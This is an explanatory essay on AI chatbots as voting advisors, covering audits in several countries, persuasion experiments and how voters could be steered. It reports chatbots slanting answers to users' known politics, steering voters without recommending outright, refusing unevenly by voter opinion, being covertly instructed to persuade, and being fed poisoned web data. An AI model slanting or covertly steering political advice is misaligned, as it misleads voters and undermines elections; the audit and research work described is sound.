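The Dutch data protection authority audited four chatbots before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. It used statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to build profiles that fitted different parties, then asked each chatbot for the top three parties for each profile, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). The chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

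The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Fifteen parties held seats in the Dutch parliament at the time (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025). If each party had the same number of profiles, these two should have come first in about 13% of cases.

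Chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV for most right-wing conservative ones, and hardly ever recommended a party in the political centre. The authority compares this pattern to a vacuum cleaner. Chatbots almost never ranked the Christian democratic CDA or the farmers' party BBB first, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

This is worse than choosing the second-best party from a close field. A chatbot might tell a voter who agrees with the CDA on everything that her best match is the PVV, which has very different views on immigration and Islam. If she knows Dutch politics well, she will probably dismiss the advice, but the less informed voters whom epistocrats worry about might not.

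### Advice about the wrong parties

Chatbots did even worse with Dutch local politics, where many parties exist in only one municipality. On 12 March 2026, shortly before the municipal elections, a headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page reported the authority's warning that chatbots ignored local parties. According to *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encrypted email company Beeble, the authority tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral, and fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. Such parties often win a significant share of the local vote, but little is written about them online, so a chatbot asked about parking or a new housing estate will tend to recommend national parties instead.

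Some developers built AI voting aids for these elections, and several of these aids recommended parties that weren't standing. Reports of errors came from Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen. The interior minister told parliament that one of the aids, keus.nl, ran on Anthropic's Claude and that its creator had taken it offline (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2026).

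The minister argued that such tools remain unreliable even with very strict instructions, because language models predict likely text and don't work from local programmes that experts have checked. He is probably right that instructions aren't enough, but developers can also give the model the official list of parties and use ordinary software to reject any answer that names a party not on it. BallotBot, which drew its answers from California's official voter guide, shows that a purpose-built advisor can be accurate when it has good documents. For Dutch local elections, somebody would have to collect and check party programmes from hundreds of municipalities, which is much more work than building the chatbot.

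In an audit of a national election in Hungary, chatbots also named parties that weren't standing. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, using party positions from a draft questionnaire by the Hungarian VAA Voksmonitor. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) covers two of the voter profiles, one matching Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years, and the other matching Tisza, its main challenger. The researchers asked each chatbot for voting advice ten times per profile. The table shows the number of answers out of ten.

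| | ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | ChatGPT, Tisza profile | Gemini, Fidesz profile | Gemini, Tisza profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out the matching party | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Mentioned Tisza at all | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Discussed parties not standing | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Only Gemini openly told a user whom to vote for, and only when the profile matched Fidesz. In the other cases, the chatbots wrote long analyses that made some parties look much more suitable than others, sometimes after declining to give advice. Half of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza profile named DK as the closest match. DK, a small party, had no significant chance of reaching the 5% of votes it needed to enter parliament, so a Tisza supporter who followed this advice would probably have wasted her vote.

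When the researchers asked for percentages instead, ChatGPT gave scores to parties that weren't standing but never to Tisza. It also scored the same Fidesz profile inconsistently, putting agreement with the socialist MSZP at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. A VAA would calculate the same figure each time. A user who asks ChatGPT only once sees a precise-looking number and can't tell that it could have been twice as high.

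With only ten answers per profile, small differences could be due to chance. A chatbot that correctly identified Tisza a quarter of the time would miss it all ten times in about 6% of such tests. But chance can't plausibly explain why Gemini identified Fidesz all ten times and Tisza only once.

Outdated information seems a likelier cause of this than bias towards the government, because Tisza became a major party only in 2024. ChatGPT often suggested Momentum, an older opposition party that wasn't on the ballot, as a system would if most of its information about Hungarian politics came from earlier years. Either cause would mislead voters looking for an alternative to the government, and outdated information could also affect any other new party that rises quickly.

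### Japan's Communist Party and its newspaper

A chatbot sometimes keeps choosing the same party even when several fit a voter equally well. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied this during the campaign for Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. They focused on the vote for parties rather than candidates so that tactical voting would matter less. Eleven parties competed in a campaign that lasted only 13 days.

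Their imaginary voters had a gender, a region, an urban or rural home and, in most cases, one political opinion. The opinion was for or against something on one of 12 issues, such as amending the constitution or using nuclear power. All the combinations make 1,100 profiles:

2 genders × 2 types of area × 11 regions × 25 policy conditions = 1,100

The 25 conditions are the 24 opinions and a version with no opinion. Miyazaki and Hall gave the profiles to four models on each of seven days and to a fifth on five days, collecting 36,300 answers. The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that could search only the web and one that could also search the social network X. Each prompt listed the eleven parties and asked the model to name one.

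When given no opinions, the models recommended the Communist Party in 0% to 7% of answers, while three of the five models recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50%. But opposing a constitutional amendment made a Communist recommendation 37 to 98 percentage points more likely, depending on the model. Two other left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on the amendment and on nuclear power, and the larger Centrist Reform Coalition was also left of centre.

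Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to which websites the models can access. The Communist Party has made its whole website free to read, including its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* ("Red Flag"), whose masthead, signed editorials and articles look like any other newspaper's. But Japan's major newspapers have set up technical barriers to keep AI companies' programs off their sites. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and most of those links went to the Communist Party. National newspapers were the most common type in only 13%.

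A model may also mistake a party's own account for news. Miyazaki and Hall had four models classify 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times each. The models identified newspapers and broadcasters almost perfectly, but sometimes labelled party pages as news. Labelling *Akahata* as news is partly a matter of definition, since it is both a newspaper and a party's mouthpiece, but a voter would still want to know which party publishes it.

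If this explanation is right, newspapers that block AI companies to protect their copyright also make chatbots rely more on what the parties publish. Their decision is reasonable, but this side effect is worrying. The evidence for the explanation is incomplete, however. Grok cited newspapers far more than GPT-5 Mini did, yet the version of Grok with access to X showed the largest jump towards the Communists, at 98 points. Miyazaki and Hall say that the citations don't explain why the models differ. Links are also an unreliable record of what a model has read, and Gemini gave them in only 0.1% of its answers. Adding X to Grok's searches changed its sources considerably, but lowered the Communists' overall share by only one point and raised Reiwa's by two. A better test would compare one model's advice when it gets the same search results with and without the Communist Party's pages.

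The wording of the request probably contributed too. Suppose a model rates the Communists at 51 out of 100 for a voter and Reiwa at 50. If she demands a single name, it can answer "Communists" every time because of that one point. StemWijzer would put both parties near the top of a list and offer her more statements to separate them. A chatbot could similarly name both parties and ask what else she cares about.

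Chatbots' refusals to answer can also leave voters on one side of the immigration debate with less help. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party in 55% of cases when the voter had given no opinion, which seems sensible. But it also declined in about 38% of cases when the voter wanted stricter rules on foreign workers, compared with 16% for left-leaning opinions in general.

### Do chatbots recommend parties they agree with?

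People who worry about political bias in AI often ask a model for its own opinions and find that they lean left. A Danish study makes it possible to check whether those opinions predict the voting advice a model gives. Stephanie Brandl and two other political bias researchers at Danish universities tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models in February and March 2026, according to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release.

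The team first had the models answer a questionnaire that the news outlet Altinget had made for parliamentary candidates. The models' answers placed them all in the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. The team then used real candidates' answers to create fictitious voters and asked chatbots to recommend a party for each.

The chatbots named three parties disproportionately often: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. None of the three was among the two parties nearest to the chatbots' own answers. The right still did badly overall, and some models never put the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Asking a model for its opinions is much easier than testing its advice, but it seems a poor way to find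 out which parties it will recommend.

### Why the favourites differ

Training data must be part of the explanation. The Danish researchers gave the models no background information, so the models relied on what they had already learned, and search results can't have caused the skew there. Brandl points out that most chatbots learn mainly from English-language text, much of it American, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the chatbots have learned about Danish parties. Such gaps would hurt small and new parties most, as in the Dutch municipalities and Hungary. But they don't explain everything, because the Moderates and the Denmark Democrats both entered parliament for the first time in 2022, and only one became a favourite.

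A chatbot might also have learned enough about the parties but compare them in an odd way. The directional model of voting, for example, can favour a party that goes further than the voter would. Suppose a voter answers "agree" to three statements. Party M, a moderate party, does the same, while Party R answers "strongly agree" to all three. On a scale from −2 to 2, the distances and directional scores are:

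distance to M = 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, distance to R = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

score of M = (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 3, score of R = (1 × 2) + (1 × 2) + (1 × 2) = 6

Party M agrees with the voter perfectly, but party R comes out as the better match. A chatbot that matched voters this way would rarely recommend a party near the middle, which is the pattern the Dutch authority found. Atkinson and Saproza suggested that this could also explain why Gemini favored the AfD in Germany.

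The directional explanation can't account for all of the results, though. The Dutch Socialist Party is further left than GroenLinks-PvdA on many economic questions, yet the chatbots named it much less often. Perhaps they simply named a well-known party on the voter's side of politics. In Denmark, the success of the Moderates contradicts the directional explanation.

The audits also used different prompts, which may explain some of the differences between countries. The Dutch authority asked for a top three, while Miyazaki and Hall asked for one party from a list. Liberties let the chatbots choose which parties to discuss, which allowed them to mistakenly leave out Tisza and include Momentum. Listing the parties in the prompt would have kept Momentum out, but most voters don't supply a list.

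### Does the advice depend on who is asking?

An audit with anonymous profiles can miss sycophancy. An advisor should respond much more to a voter's stated opinions than to her gender. In the Japanese study, opinions could change the chance of a particular recommendation by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender changed the chance of a Liberal Democratic recommendation by at most seven. Sycophancy begins when the chatbot also adapts the facts to the user. A user who says she is a conservative and asks where a party stands on pensions should get the same answer as a socialist.

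Researchers therefore have to distinguish which party a model's answers resemble from how far those answers shift to suit the user. Miyazaki and Hall cite GermanPartiesQA, a benchmark by Jan Batzner and colleagues that covers both.

A chatbot may retain a user's politics from earlier conversations, so real users don't need to state them. Most audits exclude this history by starting a clean session or querying the model through a programming interface, which also omits some of the public version's instructions and tools. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton University audit that used real users' accounts. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterms, 160 people in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that put political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts.

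The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no information about which setting had produced it. Each setting was repeated because answers differ even when the setting stays the same. For example, if two answers under the same setting differ by 0.5 points on average, and two under different settings differ by 0.6, memory accounts for 0.1 points.

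The actual effect was roughly that size. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Both shifts were statistically significant, but a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale is too small to notice in a single answer. Averages can hide larger changes. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, and one rated −3, which recommended the Democratic candidate, with memory on.

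Some of this may be good advice. If ChatGPT has stored the fact that a user is a nurse, its answer might reasonably include more about the candidates' hospital policies when she asks how to vote. But memory changed the slant most for questions about news, which is more troubling. There is much less excuse for giving Democrats and Republicans different accounts of a campaign rally, because what happened there doesn't depend on who is asking. The effect is small, and the team calls its analysis preliminary, but this slant would tend to strengthen the beliefs that an advisor is supposed to help voters examine.

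### Are the benchmarks neutral?

All these results depend on what is counted as the right answer. The Dutch authority treats StemWijzer and Kieskompas as balanced and verifiable, and says that they offer information rather than voting advice. But the two tools often disagreed in 2006, so a chatbot that disagrees with StemWijzer about which party best matches an ordinary voter may be no more wrong than Kieskompas.

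Profiles that copy one party's positions avoid most of this problem. The copied party agrees with the voter on every statement, so it comes first or ties for first whether a tool counts agreements or uses either distance rule. Only something like the directional model would rank another party first, and few people would accept that as a reason to overlook a perfect match. The Dutch and Hungarian failures are therefore hard to dismiss as differences in matching method.

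A VAA's statements still come from its makers, and the party positions often come from the parties themselves. If a party has given popular answers that it doesn't mean, a chatbot's placement based on the party's record might differ for good reasons. That could explain a few mismatches, but it hardly explains why Gemini picked out Tisza only once in ten attempts.

The Danish benchmark is looser because individual candidates sometimes disagree with their parties. A Conservative candidate who wants very low taxes may agree more with Liberal Alliance, and a chatbot isn't wrong to recommend that party. But if a model never recommends the Conservatives, even to simulated voters based on Conservative candidates' answers, such disagreements probably don't fully explain it.

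Voters in the Japanese study gave at most one opinion each, so there was often no single right party to recommend. Miyazaki and Hall could therefore show that the models favoured one of several suitable parties, but not how often they would have given a bad match to someone who described her views in full. They also note that voters who gave no opinion heard too little about Sanseito and Team Mirai, given those parties' vote shares. Vote shares are a doubtful standard for such voters. A chatbot would serve them better by asking what they want than by recommending parties in proportion to their popularity.

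### Do newer models do better?

Most of these audits used models that companies have since replaced, and several of the models in the Japanese tests were small and cheap even at the time. Miyazaki and Hall therefore repeated their experiment in March 2026 with four of the most powerful models then available, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These models still recommended the Communist Party when given left-leaning opinions. Later that year, Gemini 3 Flash still favoured the AfD in Atkinson and Saproza's German study.

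Evidence on the autumn's models comes mainly from the United States, where matching voters to candidates in a Senate race with two main contenders is much easier than matching them to parties in a Dutch election. The evidence also covers facts about voting more than it covers matching. Before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting such facts wrong and recommending candidates. She drew on a study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 13.9% of the answers seven chatbots gave about voting procedures in October were outdated or inaccurate. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline.

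Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The errors included registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have lost her chance to vote. The Algorithms+Elections Project also cites a *Washington Post* test in which chatbots sometimes invented electoral races or misidentified the candidates.

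Companies seem to have had more success in stopping their chatbots from telling people how to vote, at least when users ask only once. The Princeton judges found an outright recommendation in two of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But Bot Mutiny recounts that when NPR's reporters pressed five chatbots, four listed candidates to vote for. The Hungarian audit also shows that a chatbot can steer a voter towards a party without recommending it.

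Better reasoning should help with some of these failures. Comparing 30 answers with a table of party positions is easy for a current model, and a model that searches the web can look up which parties are standing. The improvement will be smaller if the model can open only the parties' own pages, or if a local party has published very little. Auditors would have to test each new model with the same profiles to find out how much has improved. The Dutch profiles would be a good choice, because a chatbot that fails to suggest the CDA to a voter who agrees with it on everything isn't ready to advise voters with more mixed views.

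## How AI advice could be used to steer voters

Most of the favouritism that auditors have found in chatbots looks accidental. Steering means deliberately changing the advice to get voters to choose a particular party. The voter may get the same bad recommendation either way, but a company has good reason to fix an accident once auditors report it, whereas anyone who steers voters on purpose will try to hide it. They can also concentrate on one close race in the last week of a campaign, when the effect has little time to fade and auditors have little time to publish. The company that owns the chatbot, advertisers, political campaigns and foreign governments could all try this.

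### The company that owns the chatbot

The owner of an AI advisor can steer voters most directly. It can train the model to favour certain answers, choose which websites the model searches, or add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. If Ruth, the voter who thought tariffs lower prices, asked about the two candidates, she might get three paragraphs about factory jobs lost to imports that would pass a fact-check but leave out prices.

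*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* recounts how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments in May 2025. The incident shows how suddenly a widely used chatbot can start pushing a political claim, although this wasn't voting advice and was too clumsy to go unnoticed. None of the audits in the Netherlands, Hungary, Japan and Denmark showed that a company had tilted its voting advice on purpose.

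Governments can also pressure the owners of AI systems. In July 2025 President Trump barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", and his AI adviser David Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, according to Fortune (2025). Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* covers a dispute over chatbots that ranked Trump last among effective presidents. Two free speech law experts thought the AI companies had a strong legal position, but a company that wants government contracts might still give way. Erikson adds that Washington could use its power over American companies to interfere in other countries' elections.

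The companies say they don't steer voters. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promises balanced answers on political topics. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT not to nudge users by concealing relevant facts or viewpoints.

Auditors can check for steering by asking a chatbot the same questions every week. Suppose the chatbot names a certain party in 30% of its answers, and someone at the company raises this to 40%. With about 350 answers from before the change and 350 from after, an auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at very little cost. A voter who sees a single answer has almost no chance of detecting it. The auditor could still miss a change that affected only real users in one region, unless she collected answers from their accounts, as the Princeton team did. Even a clear shift wouldn't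 prove intent, since an ordinary software update might have the same effect.

### Advertisers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans, and later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI (2026) says the answers remain independent of the ads. According to TechInformed, the company initially excluded political advertisers and kept all ads away from conversations about politics and health.

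Erikson worries that a company with a free chatbot has an incentive to steer users towards subjects that advertisers pay for. It could also put sponsored political content into answers, or let a campaign show different messages to different groups of voters. She doesn't report that any of this has happened. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI confirmed that it still banned political ads.

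But the company promised only to keep political ads out "this cycle", and it has already relaxed its rules on other sensitive subjects. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. A ban on political ads is also hard to define. If a private health insurer advertised in ChatGPT during a referendum on public health care, its ads could influence the vote without mentioning it.

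Voters can easily recognise a labelled ad, but they would have much more trouble noticing that an advertiser, such as an insurer, had influenced a chatbot's answer. An auditor could look for this by putting the same questions to the chatbot's free version, which carries ads, and to a plan without ads. If only the free version favoured the advertiser's side, that would be suspicious, though the two plans might use different models, which could also explain the difference.

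### Campaigns that write for chatbots

There is much better evidence that campaigns are trying. They target the text that chatbots read. A chatbot that searches the web bases its answer on a handful of pages, so a campaign can influence the answer by writing those pages or getting other sites to carry its material. Consultants call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of writing pages to rank highly on Google.

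In October 2026, Reuters described a plan that a Texas firm, Visigent, had drawn up for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. According to its report, which appeared as The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, the firm proposed to:

- publish hundreds of policy pages in a form that chatbots can easily use
- buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and produce material for YouTube and Reddit
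- track how the major chatbots answer political questions, and keep changing the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform

Minogue's campaign didn't respond to Reuters, so we don't know whether it adopted the plan. Consultants charge from a few hundred dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands for a full campaign. The news site NOTUS reports that the liberal group American Bridge publishes its research on Republican candidates' weaknesses in a format that chatbots can find. Most of the strategists NOTUS interviewed six months before the midterms had no such plans. There is little public evidence on how well these techniques work.

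Campaigns have an opportunity to influence chatbots' answers because chatbots draw on so little independent reporting. The liberal organisation Run for Something, which built a tool called CampSight to track what chatbots say about candidates, found that chatbots often left out newspapers with paywalls and news companies suing AI firms, according to Stocktonia. The chatbots cited Reddit and LinkedIn far more than Facebook. Japanese newspapers' barriers against AI companies may have similarly helped the Communist Party by limiting the independent reporting available to chatbots.

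Some of this activity helps voters. CampSight showed a candidate for a Denver-area transit board that chatbots had no information about his race. He arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the contest, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). The profiles gave chatbots accurate information that voters needed, on a site that openly lists all the candidates. Paid articles and Reddit posts are more troubling, because chatbots may not detect that a campaign is behind them, and voters may not realise it.

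Parties can manipulate a questionnaire too, by answering it tactically. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research that found several such weaknesses in Smartvote's data. But a party's answers to Smartvote appear under its own name, so its opponents can challenge them.

A voter can partly protect herself by opening the links and checking who wrote each page, or by asking the chatbot to answer again without the candidates' own material. Auditors can do more. Caucus AI's tool stores the answers that Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT give about candidates, along with their sources. If a candidate's pages suddenly made up a much larger share of those sources and the answers became more favorable to the candidate, an auditor could remove the pages from the search results and see whether the answers changed back. The independent checks that Hall proposes in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*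 would also help, because the campaign that publishes the most gains an advantage when an advisor simply repeats claims.

### Foreign governments

A foreign government can use the same techniques as Visigent without worrying about its reputation with voters. It can set up hundreds of websites that look like local news and fill them with false stories about a candidate. Some pages may end up in AI models' training data, and others may appear in a chatbot's search results. Getting into search results is faster and should work best on subjects that journalists have hardly covered, because the false pages then have little competition.

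Researchers suspect that a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda is trying to poison the data chatbots draw on, because it publishes enormous numbers of articles but has few human readers. Erikson also lists deliberate data poisoning by foreign actors among the risks to voting advice, but gives no example. The evidence that chatbots repeat false stories is much stronger than the evidence that they recommend a different party as a result.

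A voter might notice that a surprising claim comes from a website she has never heard of, and that no established newspaper reports it. Auditors can search for identical stories on many new websites, then ask chatbots about those stories in several languages. It is harder to find out who paid for the websites. It is also harder to detect false pages that a company has already used to train its chatbot, because the chatbot then gives no link to them.

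### Chatbots under orders to persuade

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether slanted advice could sway voters by having people talk to a chatbot instructed to promote a candidate. The conversations took place before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The American conversations lasted about six minutes on average.

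Brewminate reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking to a chatbot that favoured her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to one that favoured him. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Marketplace that the American effects were perhaps three to four times as large as those of a standard political advertisement.

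A shift in ratings doesn't always change votes. Someone who rates her own candidate at 90 and the opponent at 10 can move ten points and still vote the same way. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

A larger British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* the same month. In it, 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A typical model moved their ratings by 9.4 points out of 100. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

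Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when given this instruction. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of claims that were accurate fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points. Those conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, of which about 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim.

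False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Someone trying to steer voters could therefore persuade them with accurate facts that all favour one side, and fact-checking wouldn't expose this. In the *Nature* study, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, according to The Spokesman-Review.

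Later studies compared AI with skilled humans and measured people's behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, so it apparently won by supplying more information rather than by arguing more skilfully.

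In another experiment, described in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation with AI made British participants 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. This effect came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. If voting works similarly, someone could use a chatbot to steer an election without changing anyone's opinion, by having it encourage one party's supporters to vote and say nothing about voting to the other's. Auditors could test for this by counting how often the chatbot urges each group to vote. However, signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and voting advice applications haven't clearly raised turnout.

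In all of these studies, researchers recruited people and instructed a chatbot to persuade them. The nearest equivalent in real campaigns is the software that texts voters in a candidate's style, which Javaid (2026) describes in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. A chatbot that someone asks for advice has no such instructions unless somebody adds them. The experiments therefore show what it might do if told to persuade, but not what ordinary advice does now.

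### Slanted answers to people who ask

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tests whether a chatbot with hidden instructions to persuade can change users' political views. The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly told it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

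Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month for everyone, that would be a shift of about 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 from the open conversation, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. During the eight weeks, the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it come up. When it did, the chatbot usually wrote only a couple of sentences about it.

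Users were also slightly more likely than others to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less inclined to keep using it, by 0.13 and 0.14 points respectively on five-point scales. A single user couldn't conclude much from such a slight impression, but the chatbot's owner might lose customers.

This is reassuring about hidden persuasion in conversations about recipes or holidays, but less so about voting advice, because a voter who asks how to vote raises the subject herself and wants a full answer. An earlier part of the same experiment is closer to her situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either gave a balanced account or was told to present social media more favourably. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the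 effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, although the topics and comparison groups differed.

A voter who asks for advice may also be less wary than people who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, and noticing a bias may not protect her. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that people who recognised that a chatbot was biased were no less susceptible to it, though those who knew more about AI were somewhat less susceptible. Suspicion did offer some protection in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, so perhaps it helps more when it forms before the conversation than during it.

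### Does the sceptics' case cover advice?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think people have greatly exaggerated AI's power over elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that mass persuasion is hard whatever the technology. Campaigns and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, yet a review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on general-election votes, and nine new experiments produced the same estimate. In another study, removing political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election had no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Rand, by contrast, told Scientific American that the chatbot experiments contradict the view that people's political opinions are extremely hard to change.

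Both sides can be right, because those experiments guarantee several minutes of a voter's attention, which campaigns struggle to get. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers should pay more attention to how many people a message reaches. But voters who ask for advice are already paying attention, so this part of the sceptics' case holds only as long as few people ask. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic's figures. But a voter needs to ask only once, and nearly 5% of British voters had done so by May.

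Simon and Altay also argue that voters have long-standing loyalties and give little weight to new information. This is true of many people who ask for advice, but not all. WhoGetsMyVote's ranking came with no arguments, yet it moved 6.7% of undecided British voters to the top-ranked party. If 5% of an electorate asked a chatbot for advice, 22% of those were undecided, and a slanted answer worked as well as that ranking, it would move about 0.07% of all votes. If the answer instead moved everyone who asked by 21 points, like the open conversation about basic income, the figure would be about 1%. The lower figure seems more realistic for a national election, because most voters know more about the main parties than about basic income.

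The sceptics' evidence is also strongest for general elections, where party labels, news coverage and rival campaigns compete with any one source. Voters have much less information in a primary or a vote on an obscure local measure. Someone trying to steer them would probably have more success there, since a few well-placed web pages could supply most of a chatbot's information about the contest, and voters who noticed something odd would have few other places to check.

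## What happens when a few companies advise many voters

A chatbot can change an election result without anyone steering it if many voters use it and its mistakes favour the same party. Use is already concentrated in a few products. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 55.7% of worldwide visits to generative-AI websites, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%, according to Similarweb figures in a Taiwanese news report, 林's *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (2026). The same three accounted for 89% of time spent in AI assistant apps, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). These figures cover all uses, of which election questions are a tiny part.

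### How shared errors add up

Suppose that N voters choose at random between two parties. A vote for Party A counts as 1 and a vote for Party B as 0, so the average of all the votes is A's share. If σ² is the variance of a single vote and ρ is the correlation between any two voters' errors, then:

variance of the mean vote = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The formula comes from adding N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of voters, then dividing by N². As the electorate grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the second stays the same.

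With a million voters and a 50% chance of either choice, σ is 0.5. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of A's share is 0.5 divided by 1,000, or 0.05 percentage points. If the correlation is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. A's share then varies as much as it would with 100 independent voters, and adding another million voters would make practically no difference.

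A little copying is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01 between votes. In the opinion leader model, some voters follow one leader and the rest follow their own judgement. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) relates this model to standard measures of correlation. Suppose each voter has a 10% chance of copying an advisor, who chooses by tossing a coin, and otherwise tosses her own coin. Two voters' choices depend on the same toss only if both copy the advisor, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and this is also the correlation between their votes. A's share of the vote is then near 55% or 45%, depending on the advisor's toss.

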